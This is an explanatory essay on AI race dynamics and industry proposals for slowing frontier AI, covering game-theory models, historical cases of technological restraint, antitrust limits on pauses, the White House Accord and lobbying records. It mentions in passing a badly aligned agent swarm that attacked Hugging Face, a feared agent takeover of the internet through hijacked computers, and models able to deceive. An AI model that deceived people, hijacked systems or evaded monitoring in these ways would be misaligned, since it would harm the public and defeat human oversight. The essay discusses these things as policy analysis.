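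The answer can change if A's entry adds to the danger, for instance by making the race closer and leaving less time for safety work. With the other assumptions unchanged, A should stay out, even while B builds, if joining would raise the risk from 10% to more than 18%. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how much danger one more company adds, and nobody has measured that.

In a more detailed model, Grace let each player divide its effort between speed and safety. She chose figures that seem to favour racing. Unsafe AI causes doom only 7% of the time, and the rival puts everything into speed. A player who puts everything into safety goes from an even chance of winning to none. In her model the player should still choose safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. If the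 rival ignored the safety work, the player would have given up the race for nothing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing to build it as a prisoner's dilemma, then objects that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. Grace's games leave out this feedback.

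### How talk of a race helps to create one

In Grace's mixed game, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same. If A's confidence drops from 85% to 75%, A builds, although nothing about B has changed. What people say about their rivals can therefore help start a race.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They worried that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 US intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a small number, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand of its own.

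Large technology companies have promoted the story of an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Politicians then use the story to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. The story could still be true, even though it suits companies that would rather avoid such rules. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves observed that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

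Some people say, as the US Treasury secretary did in 2026, that America cannot pause because China won't. Grace's answer is that if China were really the only obstacle, it could propose a joint slowdown and America would accept. So someone could change the situation, even if that person is not an American. But if each side privately doubts that the other would keep its word, neither has much reason to make the offer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may then accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

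### Strategic choice and self-fulfilling forecasts

In the 1960s many sociologists used a firm's size, technology and surroundings to explain how it was organised. John Child objected in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance* (1972) that they had left out the people who decide. The group in charge, which he called the dominant coalition, chooses which markets to enter, and a large firm can also change the markets it is in. The group acts on what it believes about the firm's surroundings, and those beliefs may be mistaken. It also decides what level of performance is good enough, so a firm that earns more than it needs can spend the difference on something its leaders value.

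For centuries, investors avoided mechanised sawmills in England because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them, as Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or abandoned. An AI executive could be equally wrong about what investors or customers would tolerate.

Child's argument is also relevant to decisions AI companies made before they came under their present pressure. Nobody forced OpenAI to release a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Grace suggested that developers could focus on narrower systems, such as medical ones, and a company that had done so would face different rivals today. But the argument is weak for a firm in a single-exit situation, which has no spare resources.

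Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of the guidance systems in nuclear missiles. MacKenzie found that people had worked hard to keep these systems improving in accuracy for decades, though many observers took the improvement for a natural path of technical progress. Engineers had to persuade sceptical officials that greater accuracy was possible, and parts of the US military wanted it so that they could hit Soviet missile silos. Airlines used similar navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough for them, they preferred reliability and lower costs, so the same basic technology developed in two directions. MacKenzie concluded that a technological trajectory is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, which continues because people expect it to and invest accordingly.

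Forecasts of AI progress often rest on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, lowered a model's prediction error by roughly 11%. This experimental result does not depend on what investors believe. But a forecast that AI will keep improving this way also assumes that someone will keep paying for tenfold increases in computing power. MacKenzie's argument applies to that assumption. Executives order chips and data centres because they expect progress, suppliers expand to fill the orders, and the extra computing power helps to make the forecast come true. Four of the paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic, which has since committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of such purchases.

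A self-fulfilling forecast can still constrain each person who faces it. If one company stopped believing in scaling, the others would keep ordering chips. MacKenzie's argument implies that enough people acting together could end a trajectory, but not that any one of them could. In a line that opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen argue that the belief that technology drives history has consequences whether or not it is true, and that it matters most when powerful people hold it.

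The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people choose the direction of technology as well as its speed, and that those with the most power usually make the choice. They wanted developers to build tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them. They pointed to renewable energy, where public pressure and subsidies had helped to redirect research. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, likewise compares technology to foliage, which grows towards whatever feeds it. On this view, an executive who cannot slow down may still be able to move researchers and computing power from dangerous capabilities to safer ones. This would harm the company less than a halt would, but the company would still fall behind its competitors if customers most wanted the dangerous capabilities.

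### Founders who feared a race

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started their companies partly because they feared what existing developers would do, so they evidently believed that one more company could change the outcome. That belief is in tension with the claim that one company's restraint would change nothing.

A new competitor may speed up the race when it arrives but not slow it when it leaves, because its rivals keep the methods and investors it helped bring in. So even if founding these companies sped up the race, that does not show that one of them could now slow it by stopping.

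### Four technologies that people held back

The historical record offers a test of this view that does not depend on anyone's account of their own motives. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people gave up a technology because of harm to others, even though they could have expected to gain substantially from it. AI leaders have another reason for restraint, because an AI catastrophe would kill them too.

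**Recombinant DNA.** In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk.

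Dozens of laboratories in several countries could probably have broken the moratorium, but no violation has come to light. The scientists gave up about seven months of work on some experiments, along with the chance to publish first. No law required this, so they held back mainly by choice, although the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded many of them, supported the moratorium. In 1976 the NIH made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The restraint soon came under strain. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing a Harvard team to clone the insulin gene admitted using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

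After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, Wired magazine told readers for years that human cloning was coming. The physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human himself: "If I don't do it, someone else will." Wired's February 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within twelve months. Karpf recounts that President Clinton had stopped federal funding for such research and that other governments had taken similar steps. Clinton's moratorium did not cover private money, but the US drug regulator soon claimed authority over any attempt to clone a human.

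Karpf explains why no rogue laboratory cloned a human. A whole team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board and risk dismissal for a procedure that had taken 277 attempts in sheep. Private investors rarely pay for research that uncertain. Scientists also gave up little by not cloning humans, because few people wanted a human clone. Gene editing is a harder test of restraint, since it could prevent inherited disease. Grace notes that a scientist in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it. Other scientists did not rush to follow him.

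**Nuclear power.** This technology was already on sale when countries restricted it. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied nuclear power and two other cases, and the organisation drew lessons from them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Italy banned nuclear power, while safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Such restraint has sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars a year and has also led to thousands of deaths, since other sources of power are more deadly. Power companies had to obey the rules, but voters and legislators chose them, and France chose differently from Italy. Although no country could stop others from building plants, restraint in some countries slowed development, because builders get cheaper and better with practice and had fewer chances to learn.

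**Geoengineering.** Releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Many governments could afford it. They have held back because nobody has done enough research to know whether the risks are small, and most climate scientists and some environmental groups have opposed the research. Disapproval was the main reason for this restraint, and one person could weaken it. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

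### How far the cases carry over to AI

Defenders of the structural view can answer that these people were resisting a weak temptation or obeying a law. AI Impacts itself gives the first objection as its main reason for doubt. Society might gain trillions of dollars from geoengineering, but no company could collect most of the money. AI companies can charge their customers directly, and Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI by early 2023. AI earns money at every stage, and Maas adds that people have found it easier to give up technologies that take a long time to develop and earn nothing along the way.

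The development of covid vaccines was closer to a commercial race. Manufacturers might have saved more than a month by vaccinating volunteers and then deliberately infecting them. But according to AI Impacts, nobody ran such a trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines without one. Medical ethics boards were an obstacle, and a company that defied them could have lost its standing and perhaps its business. So competitors can hold back during a race when the same rule binds them all. But the temptation to run such a trial may have been modest. AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing sooner.

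Such a rule would also be harder to enforce on AI developers. Inspectors can see a nuclear plant going up, but a data centre that is training a dangerous model may look much like one that is updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might be enough to cause a global disaster. In that case the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, so rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be good enough.

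Maas replies that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. Some decisions left no public record. In other cases, historians may assume that a technology was never developed because it would not have worked, when in fact someone decided against it. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, and says many need much more study.

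Cases can also be misclassified in the other direction. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. A longer list of successes would not settle the matter either, because it would leave out failed attempts at restraint. A total of 160 successes would be far more impressive out of 200 attempts than out of 20,000. The collections are also not independent, since Grace co-founded AI Impacts and drew on Maas's list for her own.

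The cases give good reason to reject the claim that people build every valuable technology as soon as they can. They are much weaker evidence that one AI company could stop while its rivals carried on. The biologists of 1974 stopped together, and the vaccine manufacturers all faced the same ethical rules. Berg held back alone in 1971, but he risked only that another scientist would publish first.

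## The view that companies can change the conditions they compete under

A third view is that a company acting alone has little room to slow down, but that companies acting together, or with a government, can change the conditions they all compete under. In Alexander's example, no fish farmer can clean the lake alone, so the farmers could agree to run their filters and pay an inspector to check that everyone does.

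Two sociologists worked out the general idea. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Anthony Giddens argued that structures last only because people keep acting on them. English speakers, for example, must follow English grammar to be understood, but by speaking they also keep the grammar in use and, over generations, change it. In *A Theory of Structure* (1992), William Sewell argued that one way people can change structures is by taking a rule from one setting and applying it in another. Amodei did this when he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, an idea he borrowed from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

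Neither sociologist thought people could change any structure they liked. The three main ways AI companies can try to change the conditions they compete under are setting an example, making promises to one another, and asking for a law.

### The race to the top

A company can set an example without any agreement with its rivals. In the strategy Amodei calls the race to the top, one company adopts a safety practice, and its rivals then come under pressure to copy it because they compete for staff, customers and good publicity. In the second of his pacing essays, Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic partly because of some responsible practice there. When one of them accepts a job, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the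 practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media exert similar pressure.

A company's example should spread cheap safety practices more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a practice costs $20 million a year, and a company without it loses five researchers, each worth $5 million a year to it. Copying the practice is cheaper than losing them. If the practice costs $2 billion a year, the company would have to lose more than 400 such researchers before copying it saved money. Slowing down is very expensive, so it should be harder to spread this way. Amodei's plan fits this pattern. Anthropic adopted outside evaluators by itself, but he wants agreements and laws to govern the pace of the whole industry.

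Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, presses Amodei on a tension Amodei concedes, that a company gains influence by leading but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to safer practices and one to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and draws its rivals into both. He thinks the industry's best practices are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them does not make up for the extra speed. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can still have some influence from second place, which leaves Anthropic with less reason to be first.

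Mowshowitz also worries, though less, that people who want jobs at Anthropic may praise a practice they hardly care about because they have to fit in there. Rivals would then overestimate how much other candidates care about it. He still expects the effects to be good most of the time.

He and Amodei disagree mainly about two quantities that nobody has measured: how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because Anthropic competes at the frontier, and how much more careful its rivals have become as a result.

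### Have safety practices spread this way?

The best candidate for a company changing the conditions it competes under is the frontier safety framework, a public document in which a company lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. This order is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic.

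But the dates fit government pressure at least as well. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish one in time for a summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI both published within about a week of that deadline. A California law, SB 53, then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies themselves set up, writes in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that the Forum played a key role in pioneering the frameworks.

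Anthropic's example probably helped, since governments could point to it as a working version of what they were asking for. But the two slowest companies acted when they had a deadline. Amodei's story about recruits is hard to check, because he refers to the practice only as "X" and doesn't name any company that copied it.

Outside evaluation may be a second example, and it spread much faster. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Seventeen days later, at the White House, the heads of five other companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because the July attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the whole industry. The other companies also promised less than Anthropic, because they did not mention giving evaluators the kind of access employees have.

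Under a bill from the California congressman Sam Liccardo, a federal centre for AI standards would identify the industry's best practice for each category of risk. A company whose models matched it would gain protection from liability under state law for that category. When one developer improved its methods, the centre would raise the standard that other companies had to meet for this protection.

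### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional restraint is a commitment to slow down if rivals do the same. Anthropic came close to making such a commitment in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the main passage. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

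In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked for the tools that such a promise needs. The signatories had different hopes for the letter. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, mainly wanted people to recognise the need for coordination. According to The Decoder, he would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in.

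In his September essay, Amodei explained why he now supported slowing down, although he had seen little sense in it in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves, so using them to study dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger with an extra year or two.

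He saw the matter as urgent partly because AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The objection weakens his case for acting within months, but not the argument that researchers can now make good use of extra time.

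Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

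Anthropic took the first step on its own, but the other two require partners. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). An endorsement is much weaker than a promise to slow down under stated conditions, and Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit xAI to anything.

Even a precise conditional promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals meet the condition. An executive who had no intention of slowing down could safely make one if he was sure that some rival would refuse. Anthropic's requirement that labs in several countries take part makes a refusal more likely. A company can show that it is sincere by making a sacrifice before its rivals act, and giving evaluators access is a modest example.

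OpenAI has since suggested a way to define the condition. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They would set the thresholds with the help of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor the model's behaviour. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI also promised to publish its own perplexity over time, although rivals could learn something from it.

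Perplexity is easy to compute, but to compare scores, companies would need to use the same test text, count its words or parts of words in the same way, and make sure that no model had seen the text in training. Perplexity also doesn't measure how dangerous a model becomes when it has access to tools. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that OpenAI's essay gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement, so a company that ignored the thresholds would face no penalty.

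### What competitors may lawfully agree

American antitrust law is an obstacle to such promises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause as one, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

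The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

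If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If every company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Notifications, verification and penalties for cheating would help a pause last, but a plaintiff could use all of them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

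Arguing that an agreement improves safety may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

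Antitrust law leaves companies several options. Any company may slow down by itself, and if its competitors do the same, courts do not treat that alone as proof of an agreement. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would limit all of them, a freedom the Supreme Court upheld in 1961. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. The law is less clear about conduct that falls between sharing safety research and jointly delaying a product. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the two federal antitrust agencies issue guidance saying they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about those agencies, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

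By 20 September 2026, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

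Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described real concern inside the labs about antitrust law before Amodei made the request, and Felstead, who opposes any general exemption, thinks Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a pact. Still, antitrust law can explain only why the companies have not signed a pact, since it has never stopped any of them from slowing down alone, or all of them from asking Congress together for a common limit.

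### What the White House Accord binds anyone to do

Legally, it binds nobody to anything. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a partisan outlet, reproduces much of its wording. Each company promised four layers of control:

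- internal monitoring of what its models can do, how well they are aligned, and whether they break into other systems
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories only agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, although it was described as "morally binding".

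None of the four promises limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Less than three weeks after rejecting Amodei's call for pacing, Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step. His support suggests that signing it did not require anyone to slow down.

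The Accord may matter later, since its signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn their promises into law. But Trump's signature does not protect the signatories from antitrust suits if their meetings lead to a joint delay. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval does not give competitors immunity unless Congress has provided for it.

### The law that Amodei wants

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared powerful AI models to aircraft. He wanted independent experts to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release.

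His November proposals reach further back, into training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
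- **Evaluators:** every frontier company would have to give outsiders access like that of its employees.
- **A speed limit:** after building a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
- **Pacing:** an agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless their safety had improved to match. Amodei proposed no figures for these levels.

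The speed limit would delay a company by less than 90 days, because its staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research twice as fast. In 90 days with the old model, the staff do work that would have taken 45 days with the new one, so the rule delays them by 45 days. If the new model speeds up research by only a quarter, the delay is 18 days, and if it makes research ten times as fast, 81. If the new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, the delay is 90 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The rule would therefore slow a company most when AI was doing nearly all the research, which is the situation Amodei fears, and hardly at all when its models helped only a little. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself, which would delay it by about 13 days if a new model made research ten times as fast.

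In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies may use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh thinks that thresholds and the power to block training together almost amount to requiring a licence to train. Parekh also thinks this part of the essay is the most far-reaching and got the least attention.

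Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does want a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but a process can only limit them. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than Amodei and outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

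### How the US government has answered

Trump dismissed the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's science and technology advisory council, argued that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he truly believed that AI could end humanity. The administration had also tried to limit state laws on AI, which left less room for states to act instead.

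Some of this reluctance came from the industry. In May 2026 officials drafted an order giving the government 90 days to review powerful models. Trump was due to sign it but delayed after industry figures, including Sacks, objected. PPC Land reports that the version he eventually signed allowed 30 days. When other executives cite the government's inaction as a reason nobody can slow down, they are citing something that people in their own industry helped cause.

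The government can also hold companies back. Fortune reports that it restricted several models in the two months before the employees' letter. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the United States could, with almost no further preparation, require its companies to pace development.

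The politics may change, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. But Parekh notes that Trump would still have to sign it, and any such law would bind only American companies. To address this, Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers too, by restricting their access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

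### Lobbying as a test of sincerity

A company that prefers a common limit should try to get one. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each company would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, so each should welcome a rule that forces them all to slow down. If a company fights every such rule, it either prefers the race or has another objection to the particular rules proposed.

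California's SB 1047 was an early test of which companies would support binding rules. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Backed laws in California, New York and Illinois; fought a ban on state AI laws; asks Congress for limits on itself |
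| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked in 2025 for federal rules to override state laws; called in 2026 for mandatory national rules |
| Google | Opposed it | Asked in 2025 for federal rules to override state laws |
| Meta | Opposed it | Refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI; funded political groups that oppose state AI laws |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the safety chapter of the European code |

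Anthropic does best on this test, though not perfectly. The three state laws it supported mainly require companies to disclose their safety procedures and incidents, which takes them little effort. It hesitated over SB 1047, which was closer to what it now wants. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. That is a reasonable excuse, but a company that only wanted to avoid strict rules would say the same.

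OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its essays. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's. Brockman gave his own money, and he may want one national law instead of fifty state laws. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. But when Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits in November, they did not ask any government to enforce them.

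Meta has mostly opposed limits, both in public and through lobbying. That record gives little reason to doubt Zuckerberg's sincerity, but it suggests he might not join a voluntary pact. If he refused, the other companies would have to accept Meta as an exception or persuade a government to impose limits on it.

Passing the test is only weak evidence of good faith. A company can spend millions supporting a law while it spends billions on a faster model, and if the law fails, it loses only the money it spent on lobbying. Some laws would also make the company that asked for them richer.

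### Who would gain from a common limit

The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they closed competitors. Il Foglio applies the idea to Amodei, but casts him as both Baptist and bootlegger. Anthropic accepts evaluators, then asks governments to impose them on its rivals, which would put the same burden on them.

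The burden would be heavier for small companies. If audits, security and legal advice cost $100 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue at a company making $50 billion and half at a start-up making $200 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules of this kind would strangle new companies and might also hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download. It adds that some evaluators have ties to Anthropic. It names Open Philanthropy as a funder of the evaluation group METR, and one of Open Philanthropy's co-founders works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself.

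Amodei's proposal partly answers this concern by exempting smaller companies. But a start-up would face the full cost of compliance just when it became good enough to threaten the leaders. He also opposes two provisions that would help a company like his: one that would stop states from passing stricter laws, and one that would protect companies from lawsuits if they complied with a federal law. An executive who wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to oppose either.

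The effect also depends on the kind of rule. Audits burden small companies more, but a speed limit at the frontier slows the leader first. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days after each major advance, a company still catching up could keep going. A capability threshold would let followers catch up with the leader and then hold every company there until it had better safeguards, so a newcomer could not overtake by being reckless. On competitive grounds alone, Anthropic should much prefer compulsory audits to compulsory pacing, but Amodei has asked for both.

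A self-interested company can still be right about the danger, just as the bootleggers' profits did not weaken the Baptists' case for closing the shops. Even so, the company should not design the remedy. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to trusting him with so much power. To meet that objection, a public agency would have to choose the evaluators and set the thresholds, and the companies would have to pay for evaluations in proportion to their revenue.

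## When slowing down is rational: what the race models show

A promise to slow down lasts only as long as each company does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game give opposite answers about whether companies do better by keeping it, because the games assume different payoffs. Some economists and AI researchers have therefore tried to work out the payoffs from factors one could in principle measure, such as a company's lead, the danger of the technology and the value of arriving first. Racing is the only rational choice in some of their models, but in others slowing down is rational too.

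A company acts rationally, in the narrow sense used here, if it does as well as it can by its own goals, given what its rivals do. When every company does this, none can gain by changing course alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

### A lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

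A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

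1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does so, its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so winning in this way is worth about *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and that is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
4. Cutting safety to win therefore pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

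The leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* (its lead divided by enmity), up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up has a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

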